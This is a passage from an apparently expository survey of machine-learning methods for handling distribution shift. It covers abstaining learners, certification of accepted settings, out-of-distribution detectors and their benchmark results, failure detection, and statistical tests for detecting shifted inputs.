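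Other problems take many more questions to learn. Some rules require a certain combination of n yes-or-no features, such as "red, and round, and not heavy". A learner that guesses "no" when unsure can learn such a rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. Noise also increases the number of observations needed. Estimating the bias of a single coin to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 740 observations by Li and colleagues' formula.

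A KWIK learner relies on the correct rule being in H and on labels from the new setting, which it requests as needed. Later algorithms build on this approach by having an agent ask a mentor.

### Declining individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, do without new labels, but their learner gets a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer; it declines all others. In their PQ model, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ

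share of inputs from p0 it declines + share of inputs from p* it answers wrongly ≤ ε

This holds for any p0 and p*, as long as the same correct rule applies to both, the rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, and the learner has enough examples from each source.

In their simplest example, the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. Suppose a vaccine keeps at every temperature tested from 3 to 7 °C but spoils at 2 °C and at 9 °C. If the safe range is an interval, its lower end lies between 2 and 3 °C and its upper end between 7 and 9 °C. The learner abstains in those two gaps and is right everywhere else, including at 50 °C, far outside its training data. This depends on the assumption that the safe range is a single interval. If the vaccine had a second safe range at very low temperatures, the learner would reject good doses stored there instead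 of abstaining.

For more complicated classes, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron, which first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It declines every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. In the drug example, a rule that predicts trouble for everyone over 65 fits the hospital's records as well as h does, so Rejectron would decline the clinic's patients.

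The batch lets the algorithm detect patterns that no single input reveals. An adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it a thousand times, and a method that judges each input separately will accept all the copies or none. Such patterns can also arise naturally, as when scans of a new disease each look normal but form a suspiciously dense group. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower case and capitals. A simplified version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted and declined to classify most capitals.

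The guarantee doesn't directly limit the share of new inputs the learner declines, but that share is at most the share it declines under p0 plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p0 and p* assign to any event. If the distance is 30 percentage points and the learner declines 1% of familiar inputs, it declines at most 31% of the new ones. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, it may decline every new input.

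A guarantee also requires more data when p* can differ from p0. If the two were identical, a learner using a class of VC dimension v could reach an error rate of roughly v/n from n examples. For arbitrary p*, the best achievable rate is roughly √(v/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, v = 10 and n = 10,000 give 0.1% when the distributions match and about 3% when p* is arbitrary. The guarantee weakens further when no rule in the class fits perfectly. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs in both settings, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below the order of 10%.

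Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where refusing to classify some inputs would be unfair. Commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs made many more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A system that declined to classify dark-skinned faces would make fewer errors but still serve those people badly, so the researchers recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

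### Accepting or rejecting the whole setting

Rejectron needs a routine that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for less in order to get faster algorithms. Their learner also receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, but it gives one verdict on the new setting as a whole. It either rejects the setting or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

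- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate under p* is at most ε.
- If the inputs under p* have the same distribution as under p0, it accepts.

The learner needs no assumptions about the new inputs, but a single rule from a known class must give the right answers in both settings. The algorithms also need the training inputs to follow a suitable distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian.

A case with two features shows how such a certificate is possible without labels. Suppose the true boundary between "yes" and "no" is a straight line through the centre of the data, and the training data fix its direction to within one degree either way. The only doubtful inputs then lie in two narrow wedges, each two degrees wide. If the inputs are spread evenly around the centre, the wedges contain 4/360, or about 1.1%, of them. The learner counts how many of the new inputs fall in the wedges. If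 1% do, the error rate is at most about 1%, however different the new inputs are in other respects, but if 30% do, the learner rejects.

For other classes, the learner compares the old and new data on the averages of the inputs, of their squares and of their products, up to some degree. If these averages match, any two simple polynomials will differ by about as much on the new data as on the old, so a polynomial that fits the training labels well also fits the new ones. Checking that the two distributions are close in every respect would take far more samples, a number that grows exponentially with the number of features.

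Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for flat boundaries, small decision trees and some other classes. They also prove that certification can be much harder than ordinary learning. For monotone rules, where switching a feature on can never change the answer from "yes" to "no", certification must take time exponential in the number of features, while ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in the square root of that number.

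If no rule is right everywhere, the learner can guarantee only an error rate of ε plus some multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. The model may therefore do badly even in an accepted setting if the right answers have changed.

Rejection doesn't show that the model would fail either. The second condition requires acceptance only when the distributions are identical, so the learner may reject a harmless change, such as the microphone whose hum made no difference to the transcripts. A system that rejected every slightly different office would meet the definition but be of little practical use.

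*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers and to small neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth (sigmoid) units, it gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in all the relevant quantities, provided the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. This expands what researchers can certify, but the guarantee covers only a network that the algorithm itself produces, not a large network that a company has already trained by ordinary methods.

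### Robust agents and causal models

An agent that acts well under many distributional shifts must know more than what usually occurs together in its training data. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable one. If an agent keeps its regret below some limit across a large set of shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates its data, which represents which things influence which others. If the agent always acts optimally, the model is exact.

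The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and someone then jams the needle at "rain". The agent will stop relying on the barometer if it has learned that weather moves the needle, but will carry an umbrella every day if it has learned only that the needle and rain go together. Someone who observes the agent's choices under enough such changes can work out what it has learned about causes. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models this way with synthetic data.

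The theorem gives a condition that robustness requires, but not a way to meet it. Years of ordinary barometer readings and weather records are compatible with either causal explanation, just as the hospital's records are compatible with either outcome at the clinic. An agent with only those records needs more information to choose between the explanations, such as from experiments, training in many different settings, or assumptions its developers build in.

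The theorem also does not cover how an agent detects a shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which follows Richens and Everitt's definition, treats an agent as a map from distributional shifts to ways of acting, so the agent receives the shift as an input. An agent could adapt perfectly once it knew that the needle had jammed and still have no way to find that out.

### The assumption behind each guarantee

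The guarantees differ mainly in what they assume about the right answers in the new setting.

| Method or result | What it offers | What unlabelled data cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | An estimate of error under p* that is right on average | The right answers have not changed |
| Domain-adaptation bound | An upper limit on error under p* | λ is small |
| "Knows what it knows" | Accurate answers and a limited number of questions | The correct rule is in the set |
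| Declining individual inputs | Few errors under p* and few refusals under p0 | One rule from a known class is right in both settings |
| Accepting or rejecting a setting | Low error under p* whenever it accepts | One rule from a known class is right in both settings, or λ is small |
| Causal-model theorem | A condition that widely robust agents must meet | The agent has learned the right causal model |

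Practical methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data also need an assumption of this kind. How safe it is depends on the subject. A doctor can reasonably assume that smoking harms lungs in the next town as it does in this one, so the right answers probably carry over. The assumption is much less safe for a bank looking for fraud, because thieves change their methods and the kind of purchase that was innocent last year may not be innocent now. A few hundred recent purchases that someone has checked would give the bank better evidence than any of these guarantees.

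## Judging whether a single input is foreign

Rejectron and the learner that accepts or rejects a whole setting both need a batch of inputs from the new setting. A hospital more often has a trained network and a single scan to judge. Engineers therefore add an OOD detector, which scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The learnability theorems rule out a detector that works in every setting, but they don't show how well a particular score works on the foreign inputs that occur in practice.

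### How the main detectors work

Most detectors reuse numbers that a classifier computes anyway. The network first turns an image x into a list of features, e(x). Its last layer then turns these into one number per class, the logit. If fₖ(x) is the logit for class k, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k|x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

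MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k|x)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), published a few months after the paper by Amodei and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the probability a network gives its top answer to detect both wrong answers and foreign inputs. In their experiments, this probability was a poor guide to how often the network was right, but it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers or foreign inputs, and a detector needs only that ordering.

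The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

energy(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

An energy-based detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives one picture the logits 9 and 4, and another the logits 3 and −2. The gap is 5 both times, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.993 for both, but the energy is about −9 for the first picture and −3 for the second. The detector would therefore treat the second as more foreign. Ordinary training doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score works to the extent that networks happen to produce larger logits for inputs like those they trained on.

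Other detectors skip the logits and measure distance between features. For each class c, engineers compute the average feature list μ_c of its training images, and they compute one covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

distance(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to departures in directions where familiar images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an image 3 units from the mean on only the first feature scores 9, while an image 20 units from the mean on only the second scores 4.

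An ensemble of networks gives a further score, the disagreement between its predictions, which estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

Outlier exposure changes the training. Developers collect some foreign examples and train the network to be unsure about them:

loss = average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on foreign examples

The target for every foreign example is an equal probability for each class (10% each in a ten-class problem), and α sets how much weight this target gets. At deployment, developers can then use the MSP as before.

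Finally, a generative model learns p(x), the probability density of the familiar inputs themselves, without any labels. The detector flags inputs with low density.

### Why a classifier may lack the information

Li and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on OOD detection that none of these scores measures whether an input is foreign. They reason that training rewards a classifier for learning whatever separates the familiar classes from one another, but not for learning what separates them all from everything else. Its features and logits may therefore not contain the information a detector needs.

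The scores also measure properties other than foreignness. A large Mahalanobis distance means the features are unusual, while a low MSP means the network gives no familiar label a high probability. A foreign input can have ordinary features and an obvious label, and a familiar input can lack both. In their view, such detectors therefore make errors that no better formula or threshold will remove.

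A small experiment supports the claim about missing information. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

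This is close to a worst case, because there are only three classes and one of them looks like the foreign one. The researchers therefore ran a broader test on four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate familiar from foreign images using the features of both. No practical detector can be trained this way, because its designers don't know which foreign inputs will arrive. On the harder foreign images, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible.

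Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given foreign dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best 32 directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on two others, so a designer without examples of the foreign data can't tell which directions to keep.

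*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) makes this second problem look worse. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to the features of ImageNet classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.989 when the fitting included other images from the same foreign dataset, and 0.917 when they held that whole dataset out. For classifiers of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the figure fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A score that involved no fitting to foreign data reached 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 it did better than a detector fitted to the wrong foreign examples.

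These results also qualify the oracle test. An oracle that trains and tests on the same foreign dataset may partly learn to recognise that dataset, in which case the gap between it and an ordinary detector overstates how much a better detector could gain. Calling what a linear classifier misses "irreducible" is also slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might do better. In Lee and Kang's tests on ImageNet classifiers, though, replacing the linear detector with a neural network raised the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991.

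### Doubt about the label

Detectors that use only the network's confidence can also miss foreign inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence on the dogs covered the same range as its confidence on real trucks, so such a detector can't tell the dogs from the trucks.

The opposite mistake, treating a familiar input as foreign, occurs with ImageNet pictures that show several objects, which networks label with low confidence. Detectors that had to separate these pictures from foreign images reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

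To see how often such mistakes occur, they tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of foreign images: classes from a larger version of ImageNet, close-ups of textures, and nature photographs. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP, which means it would detect an average of 335 out of 1,000 foreign images. Three related scores, including energy, had average rates above 60%.

A detector that guessed would have an FPR@95 of 95%, so these scores are better than guessing, but they are too weak to provide protection by themselves. The averages also hide large differences between types of input. With MSP, a standard network called ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the foreign ImageNet classes and 66% of the textures. On striped textures, the confidence-based scores did about as well as chance.

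The language results look even worse. Li and colleagues used a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. Its FPR@95 was 95% to 96% on pairs from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than guessing, and 83% to 88% on pairs of questions and Wikipedia sentences.

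However, the caption result may be less alarming than it looks, because that collection has the same task and the same three possible answers. The model can often be right about the caption pairs, so a detector that rejected them all would discard correct answers. Accepting the Wikipedia questions is harder to excuse because they belong to a different task.

### Why a rare input need not be foreign

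A generative model avoids both difficulties because it learns the distribution of the inputs without using the labels. If it assigns a low density to an input, the input is rare in the familiar data, but a rare input can still be much more likely to come from the familiar source than from any other.

Li and colleagues show this with two bell curves. Familiar numbers come from a curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and foreign ones come from N(2,1). We can compare the inputs −2 and 1.5, assuming both sources are equally common.

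| | x = −2 | x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in the familiar data | 0.054 | 0.130 |
| Density in the foreign data | 0.0001 | 0.352 |
| Chance that the input is familiar | 99.8% | 27% |

A detector that flags low density would flag −2 before 1.5, which is the wrong way round. The foreign source almost never produces −2, so a −2 is nearly always a rare familiar number. What matters is the ratio of the two densities, by Bayes' theorem:

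p(x|foreign) / p(x|familiar) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio rises with x, so the best detector flags large numbers. It has an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR@95 of 36%. A detector that flags low density, which here means numbers far from 0 in either direction, has an AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR@95 of 48%.

A bad model of the familiar data would make a better detector. Suppose the model wrongly centres familiar numbers on −10. Its density falls steadily from −10 upwards, so flagging low density amounts to flagging large numbers, and the AUROC is 0.92 again. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real features. They fitted bell curves to the features of ImageNet images, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance matrix towards a trivial one, and the detector improved at every step.

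The example also shows an advantage of density. If the foreign numbers came from N(−2,1) instead, the detector that flags large numbers would have an AUROC of 0.08, far worse than guessing, while the correct density model would still score 0.86. The density model is second best in both cases, but it doesn't fail badly in either, which has some value for a designer who doesn't know where foreign inputs will come from.

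Density has other defects, whatever the source of the foreign inputs. It depends on the units chosen, so measuring loudness on a logarithmic scale can change which of two recordings counts as rarer. The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem. Density also depends on details that may not matter. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns how common each breed is, it will typically treat any dog as 100 times more foreign than any cat, though someone trying to detect aeroplanes as foreign wants to accept both.

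One suggested fix is to measure whether an input is typical. In a bell curve with a thousand dimensions, nearly every point lies about 32 units from the centre (the square root of 1,000). The centre itself has the highest density, but its distance of zero is unlike that of any real example. It looks typical if we measure the average of the coordinates, because real examples also have averages near 0. Whether a point is typical therefore depends on which property we measure.

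These problems persist with modern image generators. A diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy versions, did reasonably well at detecting foreign nature photographs but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

### Training with foreign examples

Outlier exposure seems to answer the objection that classifiers never learn about foreign inputs, and it improves detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On foreign images that resemble the familiar ones, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.880 for MSP after ordinary training. Accuracy on familiar images fell slightly, from 95.06% to 94.63%.

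Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure caused a larger drop in accuracy, of more than 10%, on changed versions of the familiar classes, such as blurred pictures and pictures from other collections. A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures may also give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures of dogs it could have recognised. In terms of the 2016 goal, outlier exposure improves detection but makes the network perform less well on new data.

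The gain also depends on which foreign examples the network is trained on. In the same experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most foreign datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. Zhang and colleagues kept the foreign training classes out of the test, but the training outliers and one of their test sets for CIFAR-10 both come from ImageNet. Lee and Kang's results give some reason to suspect that part of the measured gain comes from this shared origin, although they did not test outlier exposure.

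Adding an explicit "something else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This method can work where engineers know roughly what foreign inputs to expect, such as empty trays on a sorting line. It is much less suitable for a car, which may encounter something new every week.

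Combining detectors helps only in some cases. Li and colleagues added the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which improved detection on textures for some models but brought no clear advantage on nature photographs or the foreign ImageNet classes. The network computes logits from features, so a dog with the features of a cat will also have the logits of a cat, and both scores can miss it.

### What larger models repaired

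The claim that nothing leads a classifier to learn features its task doesn't require is weakest for large pre-trained models. These models train on much broader data, often from the internet, before they learn their final task, so a model being trained to recognise only cats may already have learned features that distinguish cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues measured a real gain. On the foreign ImageNet classes, MSP had an FPR@95 of 77% with ResNet-50 and 56% with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. When the largest logit was the score, the rates were 80% and 45%. Across 54 models, detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy.

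But even the oracle had more than 5% error when it used the features of that very large model, and the best ordinary detector did considerably worse. The features that separated familiar from foreign classes improved very slowly as models grew. Some of the largest gains came from several models that had trained on the larger version of ImageNet from which the foreign test classes were taken. Their detection scores jumped with hardly any change in accuracy because their training data had already included the "foreign" classes.

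Pre-training therefore answers part of the objection by making fewer inputs foreign. That helps in practice, but it doesn't show how well the detector will work on an input unlike anything in the model's training data. It also makes the word "foreign" harder to apply. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note that the boundary between familiar and foreign inputs has become blurry for language models trained on huge amounts of web text. They instead try to detect requests outside the job a company has given the model, such as a cooking question to a banking assistant.

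Shaheen and Mendelson's detector records which of the model's internal features are active at each layer for ordinary requests, and how activity at one layer leads to activity at the next. It treats unusual sequences as out of scope. In an early version, looking at steps between layers instead of single layers raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 over 12 comparisons, though the FPR@95 was still 39%. The method did much worse with the smaller of their two models on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined kinds of request. They attribute this to features too coarse to tell so many kinds apart, which is much the same problem as with the cats and dogs.

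### What the benchmarks show

Benchmarks usually call foreign inputs far-OOD if they look very different from familiar ones, and near-OOD if they resemble them. Detectors do better on far-OOD inputs. The table gives AUROC figures from Zhang and colleagues. "Nearest neighbours" measures an input's distance to the closest training examples in feature space. ASH removes many of the network's internal activations and adjusts the rest before computing a score.

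| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On far-OOD images, ASH raises the ImageNet figure from the 2016 baseline's 0.852 to 0.957. If a camera sends a medical classifier a picture of the floor, such a detector has a good chance of catching it. Detectors can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't refute the main argument of Li and colleagues, who expect failures chiefly where foreign inputs share features with familiar ones. On near-OOD images, ASH gains only about two points over MSP.

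Zhang and colleagues sorted the foreign datasets for CIFAR-10 into near and far groups by what the pictures show. ImageNet's thousand classes make that difficult, so they sorted its foreign datasets by how well detectors had done on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near group by construction. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides an alternative with more than three million pictures from an industrial sorting machine and clearly defined foreign categories at several levels of difficulty.

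No detector is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance did poorly on ImageNet partly because of the features it used. Later researchers removed much of the problem by rescaling every feature list to the same length before computing the distance. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that draws on ImageNet's own validation images, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every model. Even so, the lowest FPR@95 across all models and all 21 detectors was 64.4%.

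The same work shows that benchmarks can make detectors look worse than they are. If a supposedly foreign picture contains a familiar object, a detector may be right to accept it. Cleaning 11 popular foreign datasets lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the changing rankings follow a pattern. They compared 22 scores on four collections of small images, and used a separate model that measures image similarity to sort foreign datasets into near, middle and far groups. For convolutional networks, an older design, scores based on logits did best on near inputs, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as inputs grew more distant. For vision transformers, a newer design, scores that measure how badly a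 simplified description reproduces an image's features did well at every distance.

The best choice also depended on how tightly the features of each class cluster in a network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measurements of this clustering to recommend a shortlist of detectors for a new network without using any foreign data. When they moved from one kind of convolutional network to another, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

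This work makes choosing a detector less arbitrary, at least for some networks. It doesn't answer Li and colleagues' argument, because the best of 22 detectors may still miss most of the foreign inputs that matter.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

One could also argue that a detector should look for wrong answers rather than foreign inputs, since people mostly want to know when an answer is wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticise the way research on this problem is split into separate fields, each of which leaves either relevant methods or relevant sources of failure out of its tests. When they compared methods on all these sources together, a simple softmax score like the one from 2016 performed best overall.

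Several later results support judging errors separately. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found that OOD methods were not well suited to detecting failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods known to improve OOD detection did not necessarily improve the detection of errors on familiar scans. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, simple probability scores were best at finding wrong answers on familiar images, even where other scores were better at finding foreign images.

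This change of aim alters which alarms count as false. In an invented example, a classifier receives 10,000 familiar images, of which it misclassifies 500, and 1,000 foreign images from classes it wasn't trained on. Its detector flags 335 of the foreign images and 500 of the familiar ones, including 300 that the classifier got wrong. If the goal is to find foreign inputs, all 500 flags on familiar images are false alarms. If the goal is to catch errors, only 200 of them are, because the other 300 mark images the classifier got wrong.

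But the 665 foreign images the detector accepted count against it either way, because the classifier has no right label for them and so gets every one wrong. In all, the detector catches 635 of 1,500 errors, or 42%. Judging detectors by errors answers the complaint that confidence scores flag ambiguous familiar pictures, and it avoids penalizing a detector for ignoring a harmless hum on a recording. A detector that relies on confidence still misses the dog that the network confidently calls a truck.

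Li and colleagues partly agree about the harmless changes. They note that engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture, so a detector that relies on those answers to flag such changes works against the design. For mild changes, they would often prefer a model that still answers correctly. Work such as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) assesses both abilities together, which suits a deployment where the classifier will meet difficult familiar inputs as well as new classes. The result still depends on how common each kind of input is. If the example had only 10 foreign images instead of 1,000, the same detector would catch about 59% of all errors, though it would be no better at recognising a foreign image.

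## Watching a stream of inputs and estimating accuracy

Some changes don't make any single input look unusual. Suppose a postal service reads handwritten postcodes by machine, and zeros become half as common because a large customer has moved away. Every digit still looks ordinary, so an OOD detector has nothing to flag. But if zeros used to make up 10% of the digits, a clerk who counted them would find about 50 in a thousand instead of about 100. In a batch of ten, the expected number would fall only from one to a half, which is too small a change to notice.

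### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, p*(x) = p0(x). It measures how different the two samples are, then gives a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the hypothesis is true. Engineers raise an alarm when the p-value falls below a significance level, usually 5%. If nothing has changed, 5% of tests at that level still raise an alarm.

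When each input is a single number, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the share of each sample that lies below every possible value and takes the largest gap. If 40% of old recordings but 55% of new ones are quieter than 50 decibels, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. But even a small colour photograph consists of some 3,000 numbers, and tests on so many numbers at once lose much of their power, so engineers usually summarise each input by a few numbers first.

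Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shift on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Some methods summarized each image using a general compression technique, while another used the probabilities an ordinary classifier gives for the ten classes. For those probabilities, they ran one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class and required a p-value below 0.5% instead of 5%, because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm. They also trained a domain classifier on half of the data to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than guessing on the other half, the two sources differ.

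The researchers simulated shifts by adding noise to images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by removing images of one class, and by making adversarial changes. They varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected. Using the classifier's probabilities to detect the shift worked best overall. The table gives the share of tests that detected the shift, and its last three rows also use these probabilities.

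| Number of new images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts, classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| All shifts, domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Strong rotation, movement and enlargement | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

This is convenient for developers because they can detect shifts with a classifier they already use. But with 100 images, the test detected only about half of the shifts. When only a tenth of the images were altered, it detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 66% from 10,000.

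Any summary can also miss a change in the inputs, because many different images produce the same few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues expect such misses to be very rare unless someone causes them on purpose, and they don't offer their method as a defence against attackers.

### Why a significant difference may be harmless

A small p-value shows that two sources differ, but the model may not make more mistakes as a result. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs of the same objects from the other side. The statistical test correctly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

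They also found an unexpected shift between the original training and test images in MNIST, which the dataset's creators had supposedly divided at random. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

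Collecting more data makes such alarms more likely. With ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and 10,000 old images, the largest gap is significant only if it exceeds about 17 percentage points when there are 100 new images, but 2.4 points when there are 10,000. With a million old images and a million new ones, a quarter of a point is enough. At a company that processes a million inputs a day, almost every day would differ significantly from the last.

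A result that isn't significant doesn't prove the system is safe either. The sample may be too small to reveal a shift, or the right answers may have changed while the inputs stayed the same, as with the fraud that looks like ordinary purchases.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a shift is harmful using only a few labels. The domain classifier ranks the new inputs by how confidently it classifies them as new, and a person labels those at the top. If the model gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took labels for between a thousandth and a hundredth of the images. The method is likely to overestimate the harm when only some of the inputs have changed, because the person labels the most unusual ones.

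### A test aimed at harmful shift

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) try to detect harmful shift without labels. Their method, the Detectron, adapts Rejectron's search for rival rules.

The Detectron trains a second classifier to give the right answers on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on as many new inputs as possible. With n new inputs, each disagreement counts 1/(n + 1) as much as one right answer on the training data, so disagreeing on all of them counts less than getting a single training example right. If the training data determine the answers for the new inputs, the second classifier can disagree on few of them without losing accuracy. The method then trains more of these classifiers, up to five in all, on the new inputs where none has yet disagreed with the deployed classifier.

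Even on familiar data, the rivals will disagree with the classifier on some inputs, so the researchers repeat the procedure 100 times on fresh samples of n familiar inputs. Suppose the rivals disagree with the classifier on more than three of ten familiar scans in only 5% of the repetitions. Disagreement on six of ten new scans is then unusual enough to raise an alarm. A second version averages the predictions of the classifier and its rivals and measures how uncertain the result is.

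The table compares this second version with the test that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, which was run on the classifier's probabilities. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the method detected the shift, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Probabilities, 10 inputs | Probabilities, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
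| A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 35% | 92% | 7% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 100% | 16% | 87% |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 45% | 100% | 13% | 46% |

The gain is large, especially for a hospital that has seen only ten new patients. But all three shifts lower accuracy, and the researchers set the alarm threshold using data with no shift. The results therefore show that the Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not that it would raise no alarm for a harmless one, such as the photographs from the other side.

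A successful rival also shows only that the training data don't determine the answer. In the earlier drug example, a rival could easily contradict the model about patients over 70, so the method would raise an alarm whether or not the model was right. The method can also miss errors if the family of models is unsuitable for the task. For instance, straight-line rivals may be unable to contradict a straight-line model even where both are wrong.

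When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm for people with other skin colours. They warn that a company could respond to such an alarm by withholding the system from those people instead of collecting better data.

### Following the error rate as labels arrive

Many systems receive some labels after a delay, such as when a cardholder disputes a purchase. Developers can then track the error rate directly. They will want to check it continually, but ordinary tests are valid only for a single check planned in advance. A team that runs a test at the 5% level on fresh data every day has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, even if nothing changes. Making each test stricter fixes this but delays alarms about real changes.

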